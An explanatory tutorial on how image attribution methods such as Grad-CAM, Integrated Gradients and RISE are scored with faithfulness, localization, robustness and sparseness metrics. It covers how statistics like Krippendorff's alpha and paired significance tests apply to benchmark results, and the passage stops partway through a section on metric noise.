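# How to compare image attribution methods using several metrics and significance tests

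## How attribution methods are scored and compared

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each possible class, such as "goldfish" or "balloon". The class scores don't show which parts of the picture produced them. An attribution method scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the output. The scores for one image make up an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map or heatmap because people usually view it as a coloured overlay. Developers use these maps to find faults in a model, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a model's finding.

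Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often give different maps for the same image and model. Researchers therefore rank them with metrics, which are rules that turn a map, or a method's behaviour, into a number meant to measure quality. They usually present a table with each method's average on each metric and the best figure in bold. These averages leave out a lot, because the ranking can change with the image, the dataset, the metric and its settings, and the model.

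### Four ways to make a map

The simplest map is a gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel value, that is, how fast the score would move if that value changed a little. They took the absolute value and kept the largest of a pixel's three colour channels:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{c} \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|$$

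Here $S$ is the class score and $I_{ijc}$ is the value of colour channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although nothing else raised the output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ (usually black), moves in a straight line to the real image $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

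$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so $x$ gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. For a whole image, the scores of all pixels likewise sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

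Gradient-based maps like these tend to look speckled. Grad-CAM gives broad blobs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with the last convolutional layer of the network, which holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, the feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. They averaged the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, summed the grids with those weights and set negative results to zero:

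$$L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

For VGG-16, one of the networks tested, the result is a grid of only 14 × 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the image.

Perturbation methods need no access to the model's internals. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) made masks by drawing random 7 × 7 grids of zeros and ones, enlarging them smoothly to slightly more than the image size and shifting them by a random amount. They then multiplied the image by each mask. A mask that leaves the important parts visible keeps the class probability high, so the RISE map is the average of all the masks, each weighted by the probability it produced. For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, they used 8,000 masks per image. LIME, an older method, cuts the image into patches of similar pixels ("superpixels"), hides random subsets of them and fits a linear model to the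 outputs. Each patch's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

### Why nobody can check a map directly

Attribution maps of ordinary photographs can't be checked against true maps, because nobody knows which pixels a trained network relied on. Attribution methods are meant to find that out. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) concluded that without the true maps, nobody can confirm that a metric measures what it should, and one can only check whether it gives consistent results.

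The available annotations are boxes or outlines that someone drew around the object. They record where the object is, which may differ from the evidence the classifier used. Petsiuk and colleagues gave the example of a car on a road. If the classifier has learned to treat road as evidence for "car", a correct map marks the road, but this lowers its score when it is compared with the box around the car. Sundararajan and colleagues saw something similar in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where their map also picked out the leaf. For this reason, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) treats the boxes and outlines it scores maps against as proxies.

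Hiding pixels and measuring the change in the class score doesn't show whether an attribution is correct either. If the score drops, the hidden pixels may have mattered, or the altered image may be unlike the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues couldn't think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altering the image from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they derived Integrated Gradients from axioms.

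There may not be a single correct attribution map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives each input a score of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because the first input is already 1 in the baseline and only the second changes. Both results are correct for their baselines. Nothing in the function favours one baseline over the other, and the same choice arises for every pixel in a photograph.

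Researchers can build artificial images for which they know at least part of the answer. For ordinary photographs they fall back on indirect measures.

### Four kinds of metric

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines a metric as a function that takes a model, an image, a class and an attribution map (or the method that produces it) and returns one number, the per-image score.

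Deletion is the most common measure of faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the model actually used. Sort the pixels by their score in the map, replace the top few with some neutral value, run the model, note its output for the class, replace the next few, and carry on. If the map ranks the pixels well, the output falls early. The per-image score is the average output along the way, in effect the area under the curve:

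$$Del = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} m(x_k)$$

where $m$ is the model's output for the class, $x_k$ the image after $k$ steps and $L$ the number of steps. With the most relevant pixels first, a low score is good. One can also start from the other end, with the least relevant pixels first; a good map should then leave the output intact for a long time, and a high score is good. Both orders remain in use. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) masks the cells of a 14 × 14 grid in steps of five percentiles and does so in both directions.

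Versions of this test differ in how many pixels they remove and what replaces them. Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to zero until none remained. Gevaert and colleagues stopped at 15% of the pixels, because the model's output becomes less meaningful as the image becomes less like a real photograph. The masking rule, which determines what replaces a removed pixel, can also use the dataset mean, a random colour or a blur. Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced insertion, which starts from a blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so higher scores are better. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the sum of their scores in the map. These metrics define faithfulness differently, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the fact that such definitions can rank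 the same two explanations differently.

For localization, meaning how well a map falls on the annotated object, the classic measure is the pointing game from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). Find the highest point of the map. If it lies on an annotated object of the right class, count a hit, otherwise a miss:

$$Acc = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The pointing game scores each image and class 1 for a hit or 0 for a miss. Versions differ in what counts as a hit, and *There and Back Again* (2020) allows a tolerance of 15 pixels. The game can also be very easy. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and counted any point in the box around the object as a hit. In their 1,000 photographs, a random point lands in the box about 60% of the time, so an accuracy of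 0.62 is barely better than chance.

Max-Sensitivity measures robustness, that is, how little a map changes under small changes to the image. Add small disturbances to the image, recompute the map each time and record the largest change:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|E(x) - E(y)\|$$

$E(x)$ is the map for image $x$, and $r$ is the largest disturbance allowed. Lower scores are better, although a method that returned the same map for every image would score zero, the best possible. Researchers cannot try every disturbance, so they draw some at random. The largest of 50 changes will usually exceed the largest of 3, so scores from Gevaert and colleagues, who drew 50, are not directly comparable with those from Nishankar and colleagues, who drew 3.

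Sparseness, a measure of complexity, captures how far a map concentrates its scores on few pixels. The usual formula is the Gini coefficient, familiar from income inequality. With the absolute scores of the $n$ pixels in rising order, $a_1 \le \dots \le a_n$:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\, a_i}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i}$$

A map with equal scores everywhere gets a sparseness score of 0, and a map with all its weight on one pixel gets almost 1. *NObSP* (2026) describes higher values as more focused explanations, but a focused explanation isn't necessarily correct. A map of uniformly distributed random numbers scores about 0.33, which is higher than the 0.02 to 0.04 that Nishankar and colleagues measured for RISE and lower than the 0.76 to 0.90 they measured for LIME. They warn that a coarse map can score as sparser just because it is coarse, and they don't treat sparseness as a quality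 ranking.

### What a results table averages away

Run these metrics on several methods and the raw result is one long table of per-image scores. Every entry carries five labels:

$$s(\text{method}, \text{image}, \text{metric}, \text{dataset}, \text{model})$$

Settings such as the masking rule and the random seed add further labels. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, for example, eleven methods ran on all eight networks and two more ran on a single network, which makes 90 combinations. With five metrics and 1,000 images, this gives 450,000 per-image scores, and the results tables for those metrics hold 450 averages.

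Papers nearly always average scores over images first. The version of deletion that Tomsett and colleagues took from earlier work includes the mean over the dataset in its formula, and they pointed out that earlier papers had reported only that mean. Papers can also average over other factors. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports faithfulness scores averaged over three masking rules (black, mean and blur), so readers can't tell whether a method won under all three or led because of one. A paper that uses a single model and a single dataset averages over neither, but its results don't show how the methods would score on a second model.

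The ± value after a score can describe variation between runs rather than between images. Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion score of 0.1076 ± 0.0005 for RISE on ResNet-50, against 0.1217 for LIME and 0.1232 for Grad-CAM. The 0.0005 is the standard deviation over three runs, each with new random masks. It shows that the average hardly depends on which masks are drawn, but it doesn't measure how much the score varies from one photograph to the next.

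### How precise is an average?

Suppose two methods, A and B, get these insertion scores on ten images (invented numbers, higher is better):

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
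| A − B | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.02 |

A has the better mean. It also loses on five of the ten images.

A paired comparison uses the bottom row, which gives the difference between the two methods' scores on each image. Image 8 is hard for both methods and image 9 is easy for both, and subtracting the scores removes this shared effect of the image. The standard deviation of the differences, 0.20, measures how far the difference for a single image typically lies from the mean difference. The standard error measures how far that mean would typically move with a new sample of images. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images, here 0.20/√10 = 0.064. Treating the two rows of scores as if they came from different images would have given a standard error of 0.115.

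The standard error is used to compute the 95% confidence interval, a range constructed so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges contain the true mean. For ten images, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.16, so even the sign of the difference is uncertain. If the same pattern repeats over 10,000 images, the standard deviation stays near 0.2 because the images vary as much as before, but the standard error shrinks to 0.002 and the interval to 0.016–0.024. The p-value, the probability of a mean difference at least this far from zero if the true difference were zero, falls below 10⁻²⁰, even though A still loses on half of the images.

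A p-value needs an effect size next to it, because the p-value reflects how strong the evidence is that a difference isn't zero, while the effect size measures how large the difference is. The effect size can be the mean difference (0.02), the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences (0.1), or the win rate, which is the share of images on which A scores better (50%). Comparisons of attribution methods often take their p-values from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and so doesn't assume they are normally distributed.

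Real benchmarks look much like the invented one. Tomsett and colleagues scored maps on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The confidence intervals of the means were so narrow that they barely show in the plots, while scores for single images varied widely. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives insertion scores over 100 ImageNet photographs of 0.50 (0.26) for RISE and 0.34 (0.25) for LIME. The numbers in brackets must be standard deviations between images, because a standard error of 0.26 would need a standard deviation of 2.6, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. RISE's mean is 0.16 higher, but the table doesn't include the paired differences needed to tell how often RISE scores higher on the same photograph. Assuming those differences roughly follow a bell curve, RISE scores higher on about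 67% of photographs if the two methods' scores are unrelated across images, and on about 84% if the scores have a correlation of 0.8.

The mean can also be a poor summary. Nishankar and colleagues measured the Max-Sensitivity of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on 100 images with a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The median was 2.0, but the mean was 18.1. One image had a value of 523, which alone accounts for more than 5 points of the mean.

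The same benchmark is an example of confusing the two kinds of spread. Its average faithfulness correlations lie between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues plot them inside a band of ±0.234, the typical standard deviation of the per-image scores, and conclude in the caption that the metric cannot rank methods. That band is suitable for judging a single image's score, but not a mean over many images. If each mean covers 1,000 images, as the paper states, its standard error is about 0.007, so 0.085 is about eleven standard errors from zero.

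Their better argument changes the unit of analysis, so that each network counts as one independent observation. They ranked the methods separately on each of the eight networks and tested whether the rankings agreed more than expected by chance. For faithfulness correlation, the test found no significant agreement (p = 0.57). However many photographs went into each ranking, the test has only eight observations, so it can miss real differences of moderate size between methods.

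The unit of analysis depends on the claim. The image is the natural unit for a claim about new photographs and one fixed model, provided the images are independent. Five X-rays of one patient are closer to one observation than to five, and counting them as five makes the standard error too small. The model is the unit for a claim about models in general, so adding photographs does not increase the sample size.

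## Rankings that change from image to image

An average over 10,000 photographs can be very precise and still predict the result for the next photograph poorly. Tomsett and colleagues measured how poorly in a 2019 preprint, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. Several later studies reuse their tests.

### One network, four methods and an edge detector

They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. It classified 86% of the 10,000 test images correctly. They used only one network and a few attribution methods because they wanted to study the metrics.

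Sensitivity, the simplest of the four methods, maps the absolute gradients. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the class score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels. SHAP, here in a fast version for neural networks, estimates each pixel's Shapley value, its fair share of the output as defined in game theory. Gradient × input and SHAP can also give negative scores, which mark pixels that count against the class. Tomsett and colleagues added a reference map made with a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that uses the image but not the network.

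For deletion, they replaced single pixels, up to 100 of the 1,024, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class:

$$AOPC = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

Here $f(x^{(0)})$ is the probability for the intact image, $f(x^{(k)})$ is the probability after $k$ replacements, and $L$ is the total number of replacements. The drop should be large when the most relevant pixels are replaced first and small when the least relevant are. Their version of the faithfulness correlation changes one pixel at a time, at the same 100 random positions in every image, and correlates the drops with those pixels' scores in the map. They ran each metric with two masking rules, the dataset mean and a random colour.

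### Images as raters

Psychologists can't observe a trait such as intelligence directly, so they check whether a test at least gives consistent results. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed this approach, treating the network as the person being tested, the attribution methods as a battery of tests, the metric as the scoring scheme, and each image as a rater who administers the whole battery. A metric must be consistent to be valid, but consistency doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing.

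They examined three kinds of reliability:

- Inter-rater reliability is high if the methods come out in the same order on every image.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the scores of different methods rise and fall together, so that an image that is hard for one method is hard for the others.
- Internal consistency is high if different metrics agree on which maps of a given method are good.

Psychologists also give the same test twice. Tomsett and colleagues didn't do this because their methods and their network always return the same output for the same input. But the random-colour masking rule can give different results each time, so repeating it on the same images would have shown how much of each score was due to chance.

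They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. If two psychologists disagree about one patient, at least one is wrong, but two photographs can produce different rankings without any error, because a method may give a better map for a large dog than for a distant ship. Disagreement between images therefore reflects both errors in the metric and real differences in map quality.

### Computing Krippendorff's alpha

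The statistic they used for agreement between images is Krippendorff's alpha. It comes from content analysis, where several people sort the same texts into categories:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the formulas for both, and a small case is enough to see how they work. Suppose that on three of four images a metric puts three methods in the order A, B, C, and on the fourth image in the order C, B, A. The ranks are:

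| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The observed disagreement is the squared difference between a method's ranks on two images, averaged over all pairs of images and then over all methods. Four images make six pairs. Method A's ranks are the same in three pairs and differ by two in the other three, so its average squared difference is (3 × 0 + 3 × 4)/6 = 2. The average is also 2 for method C and is 0 for method B, so the observed disagreement is (2 + 0 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.333.

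For the expected disagreement, put all twelve ranks into one pool, ignore which method they belong to and compare every pair. Of the 66 pairs, 18 are equal, 32 differ by one place and 16 differ by two. The average squared difference is (32 × 1 + 16 × 4)/66 = 1.455. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.333/1.455, or about 0.08. (Krippendorff's formula for ranks also weights each difference by how often the ranks occur. Without ties, this multiplies both disagreements by the same number and cancels out.)

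Alpha is this close to chance, even though three of the four images agree completely, because three of the six pairs of images have identical rankings and the other three have opposite ones. The small sample also lowers alpha, which would be 0.25 with thousands of images in the same three-to-one proportion. In large samples without ties, alpha equals the average rank correlation between two randomly chosen images, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

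For two methods and many images, alpha depends only on the win rate $w$:

$$\alpha = (2w - 1)^2$$

A win rate of 60% gives an alpha of 0.04, and 75% gives 0.25. Tomsett and colleagues cite 0.65 as the value below which researchers often regard raters as unreliable. One method would have to win on about 90% of the images to reach 0.65.

### The measured agreement

None of the metrics came near that floor. The table shows a selection of the alphas:

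| Metric | Mean, with edge detector | Random colour, with edge detector | Mean, four methods only | Random colour, four methods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
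| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The highest value is 0.48, with a 99.9% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.50, so a larger sample of images would hardly change it. The number of pixels removed and the masking rule matter much more.

The highest alpha is also partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low on most images when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Without it, alpha falls to 0.37. Alpha therefore depends on which methods are compared, and adding an obviously poor one can raise it. This matters when using alpha to choose between metrics, as Gevaert and colleagues do.

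Inter-method reliability was somewhat better for deletion. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, the average rank correlation between two methods' scores was 0.47 to 0.67 for the four real methods, compared with only 0.13 to 0.18 for the faithfulness correlation. Under deletion, images that were hard for one method tended to be hard for the others, and a paired comparison removes this shared effect.

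### Does a low alpha undermine an average?

Tomsett and colleagues concluded that average scores are an unreliable guide to how faithful different methods will be on future images. This is right for a single future image. They point out that metrics assess methods as a whole, while someone making a decision from a model's output needs to know whether a particular map is faithful. A doctor with two maps of the same scan learns little about which is better from knowing which method has the higher average.

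The conclusion doesn't follow for the average over many future images. Suppose methods A and C from the earlier example are compared on 10,000 images, and A scores better on 7,500 of them. Alpha is 0.25, far below the floor, yet the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate is about 74% to 76%, and another 10,000 images of the same kind would almost certainly put A ahead again.

Test theory has a formula for this, because psychologists know that a single question is a poor measure of a person while a long test can be a good one. If $\alpha$ is the agreement between single images, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a ranking averaged over $N$ images:

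$$R_N = \frac{N\alpha}{1 + (N-1)\alpha}$$

The lowest alpha in the table, 0.04, gives a reliability of 0.81 for 100 images and more than 0.99 for 10,000. The formula assumes that the images are independent draws from one population. The reliability applies to the ranking as a whole, so two methods in it may still be too close to separate. With mean masking that started from the most relevant pixels, deep Taylor decomposition and sensitivity were indistinguishable even over 10,000 images.

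Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, calculated how many images a benchmark needs to pick the same winner as the full benchmark with 95% probability. They defined the winner as the method that ranks first on the most images. Their full benchmarks had 100 to 200 images per dataset, and with ordinary training, keeping the same winner required between 26% and 81% of these images on average, depending on the group of methods. The calculation treats the shares of first places in the full benchmark as exact, so it can't reveal whether the full benchmark picked the wrong winner by chance.

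### What happens when the deletion order is reversed

Testing more images doesn't settle a ranking when two versions of a metric give different average rankings. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, when the most relevant pixels were masked first, gradient × input had the best average under mean masking and SHAP had the best under random colours. When the least relevant pixels were masked first, under both masking rules the edge detector beat all four attribution methods, although it doesn't use the network and the metric is meant to measure faithfulness to the network. Deep Taylor decomposition came second, SHAP third and gradient × input last.

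Edge-like maps score well when the least relevant pixels are replaced first, partly because an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, such as sky. Replacing those pixels with the dataset mean removes little that helps to identify the object, so the class probability stays high. The same map does badly when the most relevant pixels are replaced first, partly because the network can still use the shape of the edges. Setting every pixel along an edge to the same grey changes its contrast but leaves that shape visible. Random colours break up the shape more thoroughly, and with them the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did score better when the most relevant pixels were replaced first.

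Negative scores also affected how gradient × input and SHAP compared with random deletion. Their "least relevant" pixels were those with the most negative scores, rather than those closest to zero. Removing evidence against a class should raise its probability, but the network already gave 59% of the test images a probability above 0.99, so there was little room for an increase. Deleting these pixels first made both methods do worse than random, but both did better than random when Tomsett and colleagues kept only the 1,600 images with a probability of at most 0.8.

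Even a perfect metric could rank methods differently depending on whether the most or least relevant pixels are removed first, because the two orders test different properties. For example, a map might mark only one of two goldfish in a photograph. If the marked fish is removed first, the network still recognises a goldfish from the other one, so the map scores badly. The map scores well when everything else is removed first, because the marked fish is enough for the network to recognise a goldfish. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* treats these properties as separate criteria, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

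The correlations between metrics were also low. For each method, Tomsett and colleagues correlated the scores from two metrics across all images. Faithfulness correlation and deletion with the most relevant pixels first had correlations between 0.00 and 0.34. The correlations between the two deletion orders ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. The 0.77 probably indicates disagreement, because a high score is good in one order and bad in the other, and Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing the sign of either score. The frog photographs are consistent with this. Their maps scored better than those of other classes in one order and worse in the other, which means that the probability of the class fell further for frogs in both orders. For some images, the probability seems to fall easily whichever pixels are removed, and this has little to do with the quality of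 the map.

### Attempts to make the two orders agree

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found the same conflict with eight other methods on CIFAR-10. When they filled the removed pixels with the mean, the rank correlation between the two deletion orders was 0.01, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. When they instead replaced each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, the correlation rose to 0.58.

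Rong and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to the shape of the removed area. If a map covers the object, the grey patch has the object's outline, and a network could identify the class from that. A network they trained on the masks alone, without pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. This is strong evidence that mask shape can affect benchmarks that retrain the network on masked images, since the network can learn to use the shape of the patches. It explains less about the figures of 0.01 and 0.58, which come from tests without retraining. There, the smoother filling may help mainly because the images look more like the training data. Rong and colleagues don't expect perfect agreement, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

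Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of filling can favour a method even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$, so gradient × input removes the pixels in the best possible order. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the pixel's value, so the gradient alone gives the best order. This fits the earlier result on CIFAR-10, where mean masking amounted to setting the network's inputs to zero and gradient × input came first. Picard and colleagues also ranked more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the deletion ranking again changed with the masking rule.

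*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposed a measure that combines both deletion orders and reported consistent rankings across 40 ways of filling the removed pixels. Picard and colleagues tried it with more methods and a wider choice of fillings, and found that the rankings were still not entirely stable.

### Beyond one small network

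Tomsett and colleagues presented their results as an example of what can go wrong and warned against reading them as general facts about the metrics. They tested four methods on one small network and one dataset of tiny images. They advised readers to repeat the checks on their own data and model.

Gomez and Mouchère measured how well the rankings agreed between images, expressed as alpha, using a ResNet-50, five datasets, 12 methods and eight metrics. On photographs of cars, alpha was 0.07 for one metric and 0.61 for another. They then trained the network with masked images added and a loss function that discourages overconfidence. Averaged over metrics and datasets, alpha rose by 0.07. On the car photographs, it rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for the first metric but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for the second. The gains suggest that some of the disagreement between images comes from networks reacting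 erratically to masked images that were absent from their training, and not from real differences between the maps.

Their significance tests can't support these comparisons, though. For each way of training, they drew 5,000 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the same 100 to 200 images) and computed alpha on each. They then tested whether the two sets of alphas differed, treating every alpha as an independent observation. The number of bootstrap samples is arbitrary, and with enough of them even a tiny difference becomes significant. A confidence interval for the change in alpha, with images as the unit of analysis, would have shown whether alpha had changed.

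A different kind of metric can produce high agreement. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) joined four photographs into a mosaic, two of the target class and two of other classes, and measured the share of a map's positive scores that fell on the two target-class photographs. Over 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, alpha was 0.71 for a ResNet-50, above the customary minimum. For VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6 on every dataset. Scores still varied widely between mosaics. The metric is also easy to exploit, because a method that puts its whole score on a single pixel of a target-class photograph would get a perfect score.

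Even when one metric ranks methods consistently across images, another metric may rank them differently. In the same study, B-cos, a type of network with built-in attribution maps, did well on the share of positive scores in the right place but scored close to zero on the matching measure for negative scores, because it produces hardly any of them. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, found no correlation between the rankings from two of its faithfulness metrics and those from the others. Sarpong and Commey conclude from Tomsett and colleagues' work that researchers should use several different metrics and report where the metrics disagree.

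## Testing methods against a random map and each other on eight datasets

In 2022, Gevaert and colleagues extended the CIFAR-10 experiment by Tomsett and colleagues to 14 methods, 13 metrics and eight datasets. MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes) contain grey images of 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers) contain colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. The photographs from ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365 were 224 × 224 pixels. Each dataset had its own network, a small convolutional one for the grey images and a ResNet with 20 or 18 layers for the others. Gevaert and colleagues scored every method on 256 correctly classified images per dataset. The results therefore don't cover misclassified images, for which a developer looking for faults may most want a good map.

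They also proposed a procedure for choosing an attribution method. The user chooses a reference map, uses a small pilot study to choose the metrics, tests each method against the reference map, and then compares the most promising methods with each other. In the 2024 journal version, Gevaert and colleagues kept this outline but used a different significance test and added three methods. They also added a check that discards methods whose maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

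### A random map as the reference

The reference map gives every pixel a random number between 0 and 1. Gevaert and colleagues drew one such map for each image and compared all the methods with it.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts that Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that attribution methods scored highest, retrained the network and found that several methods performed close to random rankings. Gevaert and colleagues left this test out because a retrained network can use different pixels from the original one.

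Two 2026 papers compared Grad-CAM with random maps on 200 test images each and got very different results. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Grad-CAM beat random maps on both deletion (0.081 against 0.211, lower is better) and insertion (0.888 against 0.605, higher is better). In *AgroVisNet*, which is about recognising plant diseases, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ beat random maps on insertion (0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902) but did worse on deletion (0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225).

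*AgroVisNet* attributes the loss to the leaf filling most of the picture, which leaves plenty of evidence after a compact region is removed. The random map may also have an unfair advantage because it removes scattered pixels from every part of the leaf, while Grad-CAM removes connected patches. A coarser reference map, such as a small grid of random numbers stretched to the size of the image, would make the comparison fairer.

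Random scores are also easy to beat. An uninformative map can do much better than random scores, although the sign language paper states that its random control "bounds the performance of an uninformative map". On CIFAR-10, an edge detector that ignored the network beat all four attribution methods when the least relevant pixels were removed first. Gevaert and colleagues mention an edge detector as a stricter reference map but used random scores throughout.

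### Choosing metrics in a pilot

For the pilot, they ran every metric on 64 ImageNet images, using up to three masking rules: the dataset mean, random values and a blur. They dropped every version of a metric with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.3, meaning that its ranking of the methods varied too much from image to image. With only two methods, an alpha of 0.3 would correspond to one method beating the other on about 77% of images. If several masking rules passed for the same metric, they kept the one with the highest alpha.

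They then removed metrics that seemed redundant because their scores correlated strongly. For example, deletion correlated strongly with IROF, which removes whole image segments instead of single pixels, so they kept only IROF.

They calculated these correlations across images, separately for each method, and then averaged them. Such a correlation shows whether two metrics give high scores to the same images, but not whether they rank the methods the same way. Suppose method A gets deletion scores, where lower is better, of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three images under both of two masking rules. Method B gets 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 under the first rule and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 under the second. The two rules correlate perfectly for each method, yet A does better than B on every image under the first rule and worse on every image under the second.

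On ImageNet, the correlation between mean masking and blurring was 0.87 when the most relevant pixels were deleted first. Between mean masking and random values, it was 0.85 for deletion but only 0.54 for insertion. Gevaert and colleagues concluded that different masking rules mostly give redundant information, and that a benchmark could also save time by using only one deletion order. Neither conclusion follows from such correlations. On CIFAR-10, the method with the best average changed with the masking rule, and the ranking changed with the deletion order.

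Another weakness of choosing metrics by their alpha is that a consistent metric isn't necessarily valid. In the 2022 results, Impact Coverage had the highest alphas. To compute it, one pastes an adversarial patch (a small pattern designed to make the network choose another class) into the image and measures how well the highest-scoring pixels overlap with the patch. The patch did change the network's output, so a good map should mark at least part of it. But such patches usually have strong contrast and fine detail. According to the 2024 version, a method that simply marks areas like that would probably score well too, and the metric may favour coarse maps. A bias towards one kind of map would raise alpha, because it would favour the same methods on every image.

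A low alpha doesn't prove that a metric is bad, either. Insertion had a low alpha on almost all the datasets and is still commonly used.

### How much of a score is noise

Some disagreement between images comes from randomness in the metric itself. Sensitivity-n, which is closely related to the faithfulness correlation, removes 100 random sets of *n* pixels, one set at a time. Gevaert and colleagues measured its randomness by computing it 100 times on each of 256 images. Tomsett and colleagues had not run this kind of repeat test.

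With only 100 sets, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.1 when its true value is close to zero. An image with a true correlation of 0.02 could easily get 0.15 on one run and −0.10 on the next.

Gevaert and colleagues proposed a segmented version, Seg-Sensitivity-n, which first divides the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels and then removes random sets of segments. To compare the two versions, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each image:

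$$SNR = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}$$

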